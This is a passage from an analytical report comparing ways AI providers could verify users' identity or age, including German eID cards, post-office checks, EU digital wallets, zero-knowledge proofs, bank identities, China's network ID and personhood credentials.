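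A thief with no other information has a three-in-a-million chance of guessing the PIN, or a better one if the owner chose a birthday. After two wrong attempts, the software asks for the number printed on the card, and after a third, the chip blocks the PIN until the holder enters an unblocking code.

The connection is encrypted all the way to the eID server, the computer that communicates with the chip on the service's behalf. A company can run its own eID server or pay a provider to run one. A provider would also handle the personal data, so it would need a processor contract, just as Persona does.

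### What the service receives

Two limits apply to the data. The certificate defines which fields the service may read at all, as Personalausweisportal's *Authorization Certificates* explains on the government's official ID card site, and the user releases them by entering the PIN. The fields that a service can ask for are:

- surname, first names and any name at birth
- date and place of birth
- address
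- type of document, and the letter "D" for Germany
- a doctoral degree, if the card shows one
- a pseudonym
- a yes or no on whether the holder is above or below a certain age
- a yes or no on whether the holder lives in a certain place

A private service that reads a German ID card electronically gets no picture of the holder. The chip holds the photo and, on cards issued since 2 August 2021, normally two fingerprints, but the Bundesministerium des Innern states that the online function never uses them. By law only certain public bodies may read them, mainly the police, customs, tax investigators and the offices that handle ID cards, passports and residents' registration. Reading the fingerprints requires a separate state certificate. A 2008 government bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, already separated biometric checks by the authorities from proof of identity to businesses.

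The chip checks age by comparing dates. A service that needs to know on 5 December 2026 whether someone is at least 18 sends the date 5 December 2008, and the chip returns whether the holder was born on or before that day. The birth date stays on the card. A dishonest service could narrow down the birth date by checking one age after another, but each check would need the card and the PIN again, and a person asked for their PIN a dozen times would probably notice.

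For the pseudonym, the chip combines a secret number of its own with a public key that belongs to the service, and hashes the result:

pseudonym = hash(card's secret key combined with the service's public key)

A card always gives a particular service the same string. Each service has its own public key, so a different service gets a different string, and the two companies cannot compare their lists to find shared customers.

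A provider can therefore limit each person to one account without learning their name or storing a hash of the card's serial number, which section 20 of the ID card act probably forbids. A person also cannot get two codes by showing a passport and then a driving licence. ID offices check whether an applicant already has a valid card, so that nobody holds more than one.

The weakness is that the pseudonym belongs to the card, so a new card produces a new one. A banned user could apply for a replacement card and return unrecognised. That takes a personal visit to the ID office, a fee and some explanation if the old card was still valid, which is a much greater obstacle than paying the roughly $15 that OnlyFake charged for a forgery. An honest user whose card expires will also go unrecognised, so the provider needs some other way to carry the account over.

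The following table matches the aims that a provider might have to the smallest set of data that would serve them.

| Aim | What to request | What the provider doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep children out | Age answer | Name, birth date, address |
| One account per person | Pseudonym | Name, birth date, address |
| Restrict a service to one place | Residence answer | Name, exact address |
| Confirm German nationality | Document type and the letter "D" | Name, address |
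| Trace someone after abuse | Names, date and place of birth | Address, unless it also asks for that |

The nationality row works because ID offices issue the card only to German citizens. The card would not show whether the holder has a second nationality, so it would not have settled who counted as a foreign national under the June 2026 export directive.

Even the smallest request is not quite anonymous, because the chip always sends whether the card is valid and a value for looking it up on the list of blocked cards. The provider has no reason to keep that value after the check. Official descriptions differ on whether the chip also always sends a religious or stage name, if the card has one. The Bundesministerium des Innern says it does. According to FIM-Portal, the federal catalogue of public services, the name is an optional field and only the validity and block status are sent automatically.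 Few people have such a name on their card, but it matters which description is right for a well-known performer who wants to prove only that they are over 18.

### On-site reading

Someone without a PIN or a reader can have their card's chip read at a counter. Section 18a of the ID card act permits this when the holder is present, so that staff can copy the data into an electronic form without typing it. The act requires staff to compare the holder with the photo on the card first, which they do by eye, without software that measures the face.

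The holder then lays the card on the counter's reader. The chip checks whether the business has a state authorisation for on-site reading, and someone enters the access number printed on the front of the card, to the right of the expiry date. The encrypted data go straight into the form. They are the same kinds of data as in online use, so the photo stays on the chip.

The access number only prevents someone from reading the card unnoticed, for instance through a pocket. Anyone holding the card can see the number, so at a counter only the employee's comparison of face and photo links the card to the person presenting it. Online, the PIN provides that link.

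People are not very good at matching faces to photos. When the psychologist David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014, the officers accepted about 14% of photos that showed somebody else. The best face matching software in the US government tests does far better. But an impostor at a counter also needs a real card belonging to somebody who looks like them and risks being caught in person, so the error rates alone are not a fair measure of the two systems. Still, a counter check helps a provider less if it worries more about lookalikes than forgeries.

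A related risk is a morphed photo, which blends two faces so that both people can pass as the holder. The Bundesministerium des Innern warns ID offices to look out for these. Since May 2025 applicants can no longer bring a paper photo. A photographer has to deliver the picture electronically, or the office takes it. This removes one way to submit a morphed photo, but most adults' cards are valid for ten years, so cards with older photos will be in use until 2035.

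D-Trust already sells on-site reading of ID cards. In its brochure *Schnelles und fehlerfreies Auslesen von Personalausweisdaten vor Ort*, it says German businesses need a customer's ID card data in person for more than 500 million transactions a year, and that in most of them staff copy the card and type in the details by hand. D-Trust has an interest in a large figure, but its description of the usual practice is believable. Reading the chip replaces photocopying, which section 20 of the act restricts.

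AI companies have no counters, so they would need a partner with branches, such as a chain of shops or a bank. They would also have to ask the authority that issues the authorisations whether that partner may read cards for another company's customers. The English translation on the federal government's legal site, Gesetze im Internet's *Act on Identity Cards and Electronic Identification*, includes amendments only up to December 2011, so it lacks section 18a.

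### Identification at a post office

Deutsche Post has checked people's identities for other companies for decades through a service called Postident. Banks and phone companies use it when the law requires them to identify their customers, and any business can become a client.

In the branch version, the company that wants the check gives its customer a coupon with a code. The customer takes the coupon and an identity document to a post office. The clerk inspects the document, compares its photo with the person, records the details, and has the customer sign. Deutsche Post then sends the result to the company along with the reference from the coupon.

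A clerk who judges a card by its print and security features can miss a good forgery, whereas an on-site reader tests whether the card's chip holds the secret key. A trained person holding the card is still much better placed to spot a forgery than software checking a phone picture.

Postident also accepts documents that on-site reading cannot handle, including foreign passports. For an AI provider with users of many nationalities, this advantage may outweigh the weaker test. The provider would have to decide whether the clerk also photographs the document. Copying a German ID card requires the holder's consent, and keeping copies would bring back the storage problem that checking at a counter was meant to avoid.

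Deutsche Post also sells remote versions of Postident, including one by video call. A user who has agreed to Postident to keep their face off the internet should confirm that the identification will take place at a branch.

### What each party records

| Route | The operator handles | The AI provider can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Card reader, provider's own certificate | Nothing, if the provider runs its own eID server | Only the fields its certificate covers and the user releases |
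| Card reader, through an identification service | The released fields, and which client asked | The fields it ordered, or just a result |
| On-site reading | The released fields; staff see the printed photo | The fields it ordered, or just a result |
| Post office branch | Details from the document, signature, and which client asked | The details it ordered |

How long each of them keeps the data depends on the contract and on the GDPR, which allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires. If an AI provider needs only the result of the check, the operator's purpose ends once the result has arrived and any time for complaints has passed. The contract can set this period in days. Banks' retention periods are a bad model, because money-laundering law makes banks keep identification records for years after the customer leaves. An operator that mostly works for banks may offer those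 periods as its standard.

A provider has good reason to keep less data than it would after a photo check. There is no image for staff to review if the user appeals, and the cryptographic test doesn't need a second check. The provider only needs to record that the account passed, the date and the method, plus the pseudonym if it limits people to one account.

### How an AI provider could offer it

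Section 14 of the *Personalausweisgesetz*, as reproduced by Lexmea, allows private bodies to use data from the ID card only in the ways set out in sections 18 to 20. To use card readers, an AI company must apply for its own authorisation or hire an identification service that already has one.

The Vergabestelle für Berechtigungszertifikate (VfB) at the Federal Office of Administration handles authorisations to read the card. Personalausweisportal's *Step by Step* says an applicant must prove its identity, briefly explain its interest in using the card, ensure data protection, and give the VfB no reason to suspect misuse. The company must first work out which fields are absolutely necessary, and the VfB then decides which ones the company may read.

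The check that OpenAI and Anthropic use now has no such review. A customer of Persona chooses from a menu of tests, and nobody outside the two companies looks at the choice unless a regulator investigates later. A company that wanted to read addresses from German ID cards to stop duplicate accounts would first have to justify that to a public authority. The VfB publishes a list with each holder's name, its data protection authority, the fields it may read and the date the authorisation ends.

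According to FIM-Portal's *Berechtigungszertifikat nach PAuswG Erteilung*, a business must submit a signed form, a data protection declaration, an extract from the commercial register, and a description of why it wants the authorisation. It may add a flow chart to the description, and it must include the contract if a technical contractor is involved. The issuing office (VfB) takes one to two weeks to process the application.

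| Step | State fee |
|---|---|
| Authorisation granted | €102 |
| Application refused | €80 |
| Authorisation withdrawn or revoked | €115 |

Service Bremen's *Request authorization certificate for online ID card function* gives the same fees in English. An authorisation lasts at most three years and would cost a provider with 10,000 German users about one cent per user. The main expenses are the technical certificates, which the provider has to buy from a separate company, and the eID server, which it must either run itself or pay a specialist to run. Both have commercial prices, so the provider needs quotes.

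The technical certificates usually expire within days and renew automatically. If the VfB withdraws a company's authorisation, for instance after a breach of data protection rules, the company soon has no valid certificate, and cards stop responding to its requests. The VfB first investigates the suspected violation in a formal procedure and can involve the data protection regulators, according to Personalausweisportal's *Questions and Answers for Service Providers*.

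An identification service does most of this work for the provider. It reads the card under its own authorisation and passes the result on. According to the version of Personalausweisportal's *Step by Step* written for such services, they must hold a BSI certificate under guideline TR-03128-2 before they apply to the VfB, and an independent auditor has to test them for it. An AI provider that hires one doesn't have to go through the audit itself.

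The service may identify a person only for a particular occasion, and the rules expressly exclude repeated identification for the same client, such as for logins. This suits a one-time check when an account is opened or flagged. A provider that wanted to recognise returning cardholders by the pseudonym would need its own authorisation. It would probably also want one to enforce a limit of one account per person, because the pseudonym depends on the certificate used to read the card, and here that certificate belongs to the identification service.

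It is less clear whether a company from outside the EU can apply. The portal's four conditions don't mention where an applicant is based, though the register extract implies that it must be a registered company. OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid the question because each has an Irish subsidiary that could apply in its own name. An American or Asian provider without a European company should ask the VfB before it builds anything, or use an identification service. The same applies to a vendor like Persona, which would apparently also need the BSI's certificate because it would be identifying people for third parties.

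The VfB's public list is the better place to check whether a particular AI company accepts the card. AusweisApp also publishes a list, but acknowledges that it is incomplete. A company that uses an identification service would not appear on either list under its own name, so users would have to rely on its help pages to mention the option.

### Tying the result to an account

An identity check on a card proves something about a person. The provider still has to connect that person to the right account. Online this is fairly easy, because the user starts from the account while logged in and returns to the same browser session. At a counter the provider needs a one-time code, and the process could go like this:

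1. The logged-in user chooses the counter. The provider creates a random code, stores it with the account, and gives it an expiry date two or three weeks away.
2. The user prints the code as a barcode or writes it down. It contains no name, email address or account number.
3. The employee scans the code, checks the person and the card, and sends the code back to the provider with the result.
4. The provider marks the account as verified, cancels the code, and emails the user.

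Codes should be long, because a mistyped code could match another user's open code and put a stranger's identity on that user's account. If 10,000 people have open six-digit codes, this would happen with about one in a hundred mistyped codes, since there are only a million possible codes. With ten characters from an alphabet of 32, the chance falls to about one in 110 billion. Scanning a barcode avoids the need to type a code.

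Codes do not protect against someone who deceives the cardholder. Fraudsters in Germany have used fake job adverts to persuade applicants to "identify themselves" in a process that actually opened a bank account in the applicant's name. The same trick would work for AI accounts, because the card is genuine and the face matches even though the fraudster controls the account. Every method in this report is vulnerable to it, including the selfie. A provider can reduce the risk by plainly telling the cardholder, at the counter or on the screen, that the check is for an AI account and showing part of the account's email address, so that a job applicant has a chance to notice the deception.

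### Counters and cards in other countries

Few countries combine a card that private companies can read with a counter that they can hire.

| Country | Counter or card | Open to private companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Chip with PIN; on-site reading; Postident | Yes |
| United States | Post office check for Login.gov | No; companies can ask for a notary's certificate |
| United Kingdom | Post office check for GOV.UK One Login | No; companies can accept copies certified by the Post Office |
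| Switzerland | Swiss Post identifies people at the counter or the door | Yes |
| Estonia | Chip with PIN, used with a card reader | Yes |

The United States has no national ID card. Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service, lets people start an identity check online, then take a printed barcode and their ID to a participating post office. This process is close to what an AI provider would need, but Login.gov serves government agencies. A private company can ask the user to sign a statement before a notary, who checks their ID and certifies who signed. Notaries are easy to find and cheap in most states, but they produce a paper document, and someone at the provider would have to check that the notary exists.

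The United Kingdom has no national ID card either. People who can't prove their identity to GOV.UK One Login online can go to a post office, where staff scan their document and take their photo, so going there might be of little help to someone who wants to avoid a face scan. The Post Office also certifies copies of documents for anyone, for a fee, but this leaves the provider holding a copy of a passport, which careful providers try to avoid.

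Swiss Post offers the service closest to Postident. It sells identity checks to businesses, and its staff check the customer's document at a counter or on the doorstep. Most Swiss ID cards in use have no chip, so staff rely on inspecting the document, as they do in a German post office branch.

In Estonia nearly every resident has a card with a chip and uses it with a PIN, a card reader and desktop software. Banks and other private companies accept it every day. Estonia shows that ordinary people will use card readers if enough services support them, and Germany has lacked that support. However, the Estonian card gives away more than the German one. Each login sends the holder's name and national identification number, and the number itself contains the birth date and sex. Estonians can't use the card to prove that they are over 18 without identifying themselves completely, and two companies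 can match their customers by comparing numbers. For an AI provider that has promised to learn as little as possible, the German design is much better to copy.

A German authorisation certificate does not work with Estonian or Spanish ID cards, so a provider that wanted to cover the whole EU this way would have to connect to each country's system separately. Phone wallets are meant to remove that obstacle, but they require a phone.

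### Where these routes fail

A missing or forgotten PIN is probably the most common obstacle to online use. Many Germans have a card whose online function is switched on but have never chosen a PIN, or chose one years ago for a single tax return. The local ID office can set a new PIN and switch the function on, and both services have been free since January 2021. But a user locked out of a chatbot on a Saturday has to wait until at least Monday for a PIN, and in a large city the next appointment may be weeks away.

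Cards with the online function switched off are a smaller and shrinking problem. Applicants could choose to leave the function off until July 2017, and since adults' cards last ten years, the last of these cards will expire by the summer of 2027. The function is also inactive on cards that people applied for before they turned 16. This affects some of the youngest customers of a provider with a minimum age of 18, since a card issued at 15 can still be valid at 20.

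Many foreign residents of Germany also have a card with an online function. The electronic residence permit, which people from outside the EU have received since September 2011, has the same online function as the German ID card. Germany had issued about eight million of these permits by January 2018, along with nearly 53 million ID cards. Citizens of other EU and European Economic Area countries can apply for a separate eID card, which stores their name, birth date, birthplace and address. A 2019 bill in the Bundestag described it as a simple chip card that is not an identity document in the usual sense. Because the card is not meant to be shown to people, an EU citizen at a counter would use their own country's card or passport instead, and an on-site reader might not help them. Tourists, recent arrivals and people outside Germany have no German card.

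Distance and opening hours affect the counter routes most. A retired person in a village may live next door to a post office or more than ten kilometres from one, and someone who works shifts may never be free when it is open. Some disabled people can't make the trip at all. These are reasons to offer the counter as one of several options rather than leave it out, since people who can't travel can still choose the selfie. Counter checks also cost the provider more per person than software checks, which limits how many people it will want to send there.

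When a customer's ID is checked at a counter, Deutsche Post also learns that this person has dealings with a particular AI company, and when. An identification service learns the same. For most people that is harmless, but it is one more record that the police could ask for, and in a small place the clerk may know the customer. A neutral label on the coupon would hide the company's name from the clerk, but seeing that name helps warn victims of fake job adverts.

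The card reader does better on this point if the provider has its own authorisation. The VfB knows which companies hold certificates but takes no part when a citizen uses the card. The provider's server downloads the list of blocked cards and checks the card against it, so the state doesn't learn that a particular person has just shown their card to ChatGPT. In Estonia, by contrast, the service normally checks with the certificate authority at each login that the card is still valid, so the authority can see that a card was in use and which service made the request.

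The best argument for including a face check is that cards can be lent. A PIN proves only that whoever typed it knows it. A parent can give a teenager the card and PIN, and someone can be paid €50 to verify a stranger's account. A face check doesn't help when the cardholder is willing, because the cardholder could also take a selfie for the other person. It does help when the cardholder is a confused elderly relative whose PIN is on a note beside the card, or a partner who has been threatened. Reading the card on site catches those cases if the clerk carefully compares the customer's face with the card photo.

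Malware is a further risk with the simplest card readers. They have no keypad, so the user types the PIN on the computer's keyboard, where malware can record it and then use the card for as long as it lies on the reader. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated this in 2010. A reader with its own keypad keeps malware from recording the PIN, and taking the card off any reader after each use limits the damage.

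A flaw in the chips themselves would be much worse, because it would affect everyone at once. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards after researchers found that the chips had generated weak keys, and many people could not use their cards online until they updated them. An AI provider that accepted only the national card would have locked out its users there the same day.

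## Digital wallets, bank identities and proofs of a single fact

The European Union requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials and presents them to services, so that electronic identification works across borders. An AI provider could receive a signed name from the wallet, or only a signed confirmation that the user is over 18, without the user having to photograph a passport. Bank logins, China's network ID and "personhood credentials" also let people prove something about themselves without sending a document to each service. These systems differ in how much the service learns, who else finds out about the visit, and whether the user needs a smartphone or a face scan.

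### How a wallet presents a credential

1. The issuing authority confirms who the applicant is. The phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one in its security chip. The authority puts the public key into the credential together with the holder's data, and signs it.
2. When a service needs to know something, it sends the wallet a list of the fields it wants, a certificate showing who it is, and a new random number.
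3. The wallet displays the service's name and the fields. The user agrees or refuses, and unlocks the credential with a PIN, fingerprint or face, which the phone checks by itself.
4. The wallet sends the chosen fields with the authority's signature, and signs the random number with the phone's secret key.
5. The service verifies both signatures and checks that the authority hasn't revoked the credential.

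The authority's signature proves that the data are genuine. The signed random number proves that they come from the phone that received the credential, since a thief who copied the data would not have the secret key. Neither proves who is holding the phone, so people can lend a wallet, just as they can lend an ID card and its PIN.

### Showing one field and hiding the rest

A signature normally covers a whole document, so removing the birth date would make the signature invalid. Most wallets avoid this problem with salted hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can work back from the string to the text. A salt is a random number added to the text before hashing.

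Suppose the authority issues a credential to Anna Berger. It generates a random salt for each field and hashes the salt, field name and value together. The strings here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Field | Value | Salt | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Berger | 9f2a | c41d |
| First name | Anna | 71be | 08e7 |
| Birth date | 14 March 1990 | e05c | 5a93 |
| Over 18 | Yes | 3d68 | b72f |
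| Nationality | German | a916 | 1fc0 |

The authority signs only the list of five hashes and the phone's public key. Anna's phone stores the signed list and the full table. To prove to a chatbot service that Anna is over 18, her wallet sends the signed list and one line of the table: "3d68, over 18, yes". The service hashes that line, gets b72f, and finds it on the signed list. It cannot tell what the other four hashes stand for.

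The salts stop the service from working out a birth date from its hash. Without them, a computer could hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century in well under a second and see which one produced 5a93. With a 128-bit salt, each date has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, which is far too many to try.

Because the method uses hashes, it can only reveal facts the authority recorded in advance. The chip in a German ID card, by contrast, can compare the holder's birth date with any date the service sends. If the only age threshold the authority recorded is 18, an adult can use "over 18" for a service that requires users to be over 13, but a 15-year-old would have to reveal their birth date.

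### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Anna's signed list is the same every time she presents it. If a chatbot company and a dating site compared their records, they could tell from the matching signature that they had the same customer, even though neither had her name. Authorities can reduce the problem by issuing a batch of copies, each with new salts and a new phone key, and having the wallet use each copy once. Two services then see different lists. But if the authority kept a record of the copies it signed and a service handed over the list it received, the authority could still identify Anna.

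A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In this small example, Anna's wallet proves that it knows a secret number, 7. The public number that goes with it is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. (In real systems the numbers are so large that nobody can get from the public number back to the secret one.)

1. The wallet picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 23, which is 16.
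2. The service sends a random challenge, 3.
3. The wallet calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The service calculates 2³, which is 8, and the remainder of 16 × 13³ divided by 23, which is also 8. They match.

The service never sees the 7, because the random 4 masks it. The wallet picks a new random number each time, so the messages will be different next time. Somebody who doesn't know the secret can only pass by guessing the challenge beforehand, which would work one time in 11 here and practically never with the much larger numbers used in practice.

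Services could still recognize Anna by the public 13 if she used it everywhere. With a zero-knowledge credential, the wallet does not reveal the signed list. It proves that it holds a list with a valid signature from the authority, that the list contains "over 18, yes", and that the matching secret key is in this phone. Services cannot connect two such proofs, even with the authority's help.

In June 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the EU's draft wallet design, which relied on hashes, could not give users this protection. The security chips in phones were one practical obstacle, because they support older kinds of signature that don't suit these proofs. In 2025 Google published code for making zero-knowledge proofs about the older signatures, so authorities may not have to replace their systems.

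A zero-knowledge proof gives limited protection to someone who is logged in to ChatGPT, because OpenAI can already connect their visits through the account. The proof still prevents the account from being connected to the person's activity elsewhere or to their name in the state's records. It also makes it harder to detect people lending their credentials, because a service can't tell that one adult's phone has produced proofs for a thousand strangers. A service can counter this by requiring a pseudonym that stays the same for each person at that service.

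### Europe's wallets at the deadline

The wallet comes from the eIDAS regulation, the European Union's law on electronic identification, as amended in 2024. Each member state must provide at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, which is 24 months after certain implementing rules took effect. Those rules include *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), which was published on 4 December 2024 and took effect twenty days later.

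Most countries will miss the deadline. By mid-September, three of the 27 EU countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Latvia is still preparing its regulations and the purchase of its app, and expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible, said that practically no country would be on time. The Commission has contributed to the delay, because it is still working on the certification requirements that every wallet has to meet.

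Germany plans to launch its digital wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027, nine days late. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *2027 geht es los* (2026) still gave that date on 3 December. About 40 partners from business, science and public administration will take part at launch, according to Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026). Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reports that the first version will hold only the digital ID card, with the driving licence and a credential containing a photo to follow. In September the developers were still looking for outside security specialists, and the BSI planned to publish its security guideline for the wallet only at the end of the year. The government has hinted that it could postpone the launch because of remaining risks. The ministry rejects the concerns of data protection advocates and security experts, according to Reuters.

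One of those concerns affects any AI provider that accepts d-you. When somebody reads a German ID card online, the encrypted channel between chip and server guarantees that the data are real. The server's record of the data is not proof, because the company could have typed it in. In October 2024 the interior ministry chose a different design for the wallet, in which the state signs the data. Leisegang reports that experts have warned against this design. A thief who steals signed data can prove to a buyer that the name and birth date are genuine, which makes the data more valuable than an ordinary leaked customer list. A provider can largely avoid this risk by verifying the signature, recording the result and deleting the signed data immediately.

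National ID apps such as Spain's MiDNI existed before the EU scheme, but a service can't assume that an app made for one country will work under the European rules.

Switzerland is building its own e-ID outside the EU scheme. Voters narrowly approved it in September 2025. On 30 June 2026 the government announced that it would not launch that year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026). Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026) attributes the delay to extra security measures prompted by new developments in AI, and reports that the new launch date is undecided. Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) reports that in October a group proposed launching a slimmed-down version first. AI providers with Swiss users therefore cannot integrate the e-ID yet.

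### Whether ChatGPT must accept the wallet

Under Article 5f of the regulation, public bodies that require electronic identification online must accept wallets. Two of the article's paragraphs deal with private companies.

Article 5f(2) requires companies to accept wallets if a law or contract obliges them to use strong user authentication for online identification. Strong authentication combines at least two independent factors of different kinds, such as a device and a PIN. The article lists sectors including banking, energy, health, education and telecommunications, and exempts micro and small enterprises. Companies have until 24 December 2027, 36 months after the implementing rules took effect, to comply, and must accept a wallet only if the user asks.

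No law generally requires chatbot companies to use strong authentication. OpenAI does require hardware keys for Daybreak, its programme for security researchers, and a lawyer could argue that this is a contractual obligation under the article. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the duty broadly, as covering everyone required by law or contract to identify users with two-factor authentication. But the named sectors suggest that the drafters had banks and utilities in mind, and probably not companies that choose their own sign-in rules.

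Article 5f(3) covers very large online platforms, a category in the EU's Digital Services Act. If such a platform requires users to authenticate themselves, it must accept a wallet from any user who wants to use one, and it may request only the minimum data necessary. Article 5f(3) sets no date of its own.

ChatGPT appears to fall just outside Article 5f(3), which mentions only platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026, made Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms but ChatGPT a very large online search engine. On that wording, Reddit has to accept a wallet at login but ChatGPT doesn't.

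EAPIL's *The European Digital Identity Wallet* (2024), an article on a blog about private international law, reads the provision as covering search engines too. That reading has some basis, because the paragraph refers to Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, which covers both categories. But the drafters named only one of them, so a court is more likely to accept the narrower reading.

Even the broader reading might help ChatGPT users less than they hope. The designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI opened search to people without an account in February 2025, so it could argue that search doesn't require authentication. OpenAI's developer platform is a separate service, and the August announcement doesn't mention Claude.

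### What a provider takes on by accepting it

A provider can still accept wallets voluntarily, once they exist. It would have to register in the member state where it is established, which would be Ireland for OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also have to declare what it will use the wallet for and which data it will request. Under Article 5b it may not request any other data, and the state publishes the registration online. In Germany, the VfB must approve each field before a company may read it from an ID card. Article 5b doesn't provide for a comparable review of whether the company needs the data, so registration lets the public see excessive requests but may not prevent them.

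The wallet logs every service the user has dealt with and the data they sent. It also lets the user ask a service to delete that data, or report a suspicious request to the data protection authority.

Under the same rules, a vendor that handles wallet checks for other companies counts as a service itself and may not store data about the content of the transaction. Persona, which now keeps ID images for each customer, could not do so for wallet checks.

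A service that accepts wallets may not refuse pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user, and this rule could discourage providers from accepting wallets. No law requires a chatbot company to identify its users, so a user could apparently insist on a pseudonym even when the provider wants a legal name for tracing abuse. Perhaps the rule only covers the names people use at login, and a service may still ask for a legal name separately, but the text doesn't make that distinction. If the stricter reading is right, a provider that wants names has an incentive to keep photographing passports, which the rule doesn't cover, and users lose the better method.

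The pseudonyms don't prevent duplicate accounts either. Users generate them in the wallet, and the article doesn't limit a person to one per service. By contrast, the chip in a German ID card always produces the same string for the same service.

### Mobile driving licences and the EU age app

The mobile driving licence is the closest US equivalent to a wallet credential. More than a dozen states issue one, usually for a phone maker's wallet. It follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, which uses salted hashes like those in Anna's credential. Holders can use it to prove that they are over 18 or 21 without giving a birth date.

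Privacy groups worry about "phoning home", in which the service fetches the data from the issuing authority and the authority learns where the holder is showing their licence. The standard allows this, and in 2025 dozens of organisations and experts, including the American Civil Liberties Union, called on states to rule it out. States can do so because the phone can send the signed data by itself. An AI provider should find out which system a state uses before accepting its licences.

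To set up a mobile licence, users often have to send a photo of their plastic card and a face scan to the state or its contractor. They can then use the licence at many services without scanning their face again.

The European Commission has a simpler tool for age alone. In July 2025 it published a blueprint for an age verification app, which Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test. The user proves their age once, for example with an electronic ID. The app then receives a batch of proofs that the holder is over 18 and gives a website one of them. The issuer knows who the user is but not which sites they visit, and the site learns only that the user is over 18. That is enough to check age for Claude, which is for adults only, but the app cannot identify a fraudster or confirm a developer's name.

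### Bank identities and payment cards

Banks have already checked their customers' documents, and in several countries they share the result with other services. The service sends the user to the bank or a shared login system to sign in, and then receives the user's details. Most adults in Sweden and Norway have a BankID, and Denmark's MitID is a joint system of the state and the banks.

How much the service learns depends on the country. Swedish BankID passes on the holder's name and national identity number, so it has the same drawbacks as the Estonian card. The Dutch scheme iDIN was built to let a shop request only whether the customer is 18 or older, or a customer number that differs from shop to shop. The Dutch design is better for a chatbot because it can reveal less. In both schemes, the bank or the scheme's operator knows which service the customer used, so neither suits someone who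 wants to keep an AI companion account private from their bank.

For people without a smartphone, bank identities are better than wallets. Denmark gives MitID users a small device that displays codes, and Norwegian banks have long offered similar ones. Some Swedish banks issue BankID on a chip card for use with a card reader. These methods need no app and no new face scan, though the bank may have used one when the customer opened the account. A provider has to contract with each country's scheme, which makes sense only in countries where it has many users.

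A payment card is much weaker evidence but costs the user nothing extra if they already pay. It can indicate age where the law or lenders' practice limits who can hold one. In Britain only adults can get a credit card, and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, accepts credit card checks as one possible way of keeping children away from pornography. Debit cards are very weak evidence of age because British banks give them to children. American lenders often let parents add a teenager as an authorised user of their credit card, so a teenager may be able to pass a check with a card in their own name.

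The card check gives the provider, or its payment company, the card number and usually a billing name, which is more than a yes or no. The bank sees the merchant's name on the statement. A child who knows a parent's card details can pass the check unless the bank also asks the cardholder to approve the transaction. If software mistakes a paying subscriber for a teenager, the provider could reasonably accept the card it already charges instead of asking for a selfie.

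### China's network ID

China has moved identity checks from companies to the state. Under rules in force since 15 July 2025, people can apply in a government app for a network number, a string of letters and digits that stands for them online, and a matching digital certificate. The app reads the chip in their ID card and scans their face. When a website has to verify their identity, they can present the certificate instead of their name and ID number, and the website normally receives only confirmation that the person is genuine.

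A Chinese user can sign up to twenty sites this way without giving any of them their ID number, and the government presents the system as protection against leaks. Using it is voluntary, and a site that accepts it is not supposed to demand the same details again unless the law requires it or the user agrees.

The state still learns users' identities, though the companies no longer do. The Ministry of Public Security leads the system, and its platform handles websites' identity checks, so the police could compile a list of every service a person has joined. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objected to the draft in 2024 for this reason, comparing it to a monitor on everybody's online activity. The police could already trace most accounts through phone numbers, but they had to ask the companies. A central record would remove that step, and users can't check whether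 one exists.

Article 5a of the EU's eIDAS regulation requires a technical design that prevents issuers and everyone else from tracking how people use their credentials, unless the user explicitly authorises it. If the design uses only hashes, this protection depends partly on issuers not keeping the records that would make tracking possible. With zero-knowledge proofs, issuers would have no records they could use for tracking.

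### Proving that somebody is one real person

In August 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, including people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed personhood credentials, which would show a service that each account belongs to a different person without revealing anyone's name. They argued that AI systems can now imitate people convincingly and cheaply, which makes fake accounts harder to spot by their behaviour, and that puzzles such as CAPTCHAs no longer keep machines out.

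The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that the person's activity stay anonymous. Each service sees a different pseudonym, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if issuers and services pool their records. As with the German ID card, each pseudonym is derived from a secret number and something specific to the service, so a person always has the same pseudonym at a given service. The wallet adds a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential.

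The paper recommends many issuers instead of one, because a single issuer would have enormous power over who can take part online. But having many issuers weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a service accepts five issuers, one person can get five credentials and open five accounts. The reseller that ran 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once would then have needed the credentials of at least 4,000 people. Those would cost far more than 20,000 email addresses, and the provider would still not know anyone's name.

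Adler and colleagues acknowledged that people might sell or lend their credentials, and the evidence from existing systems is discouraging. In *Compressed to 0* (2024), Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman studied Idena, an online network in which people prove they are human by solving puzzles at the same time as everyone else. They found that some operators had recruited real people, who passed the test and handed over control of their accounts. The test therefore confirmed that a real person had taken it, but not that this person controlled the account.

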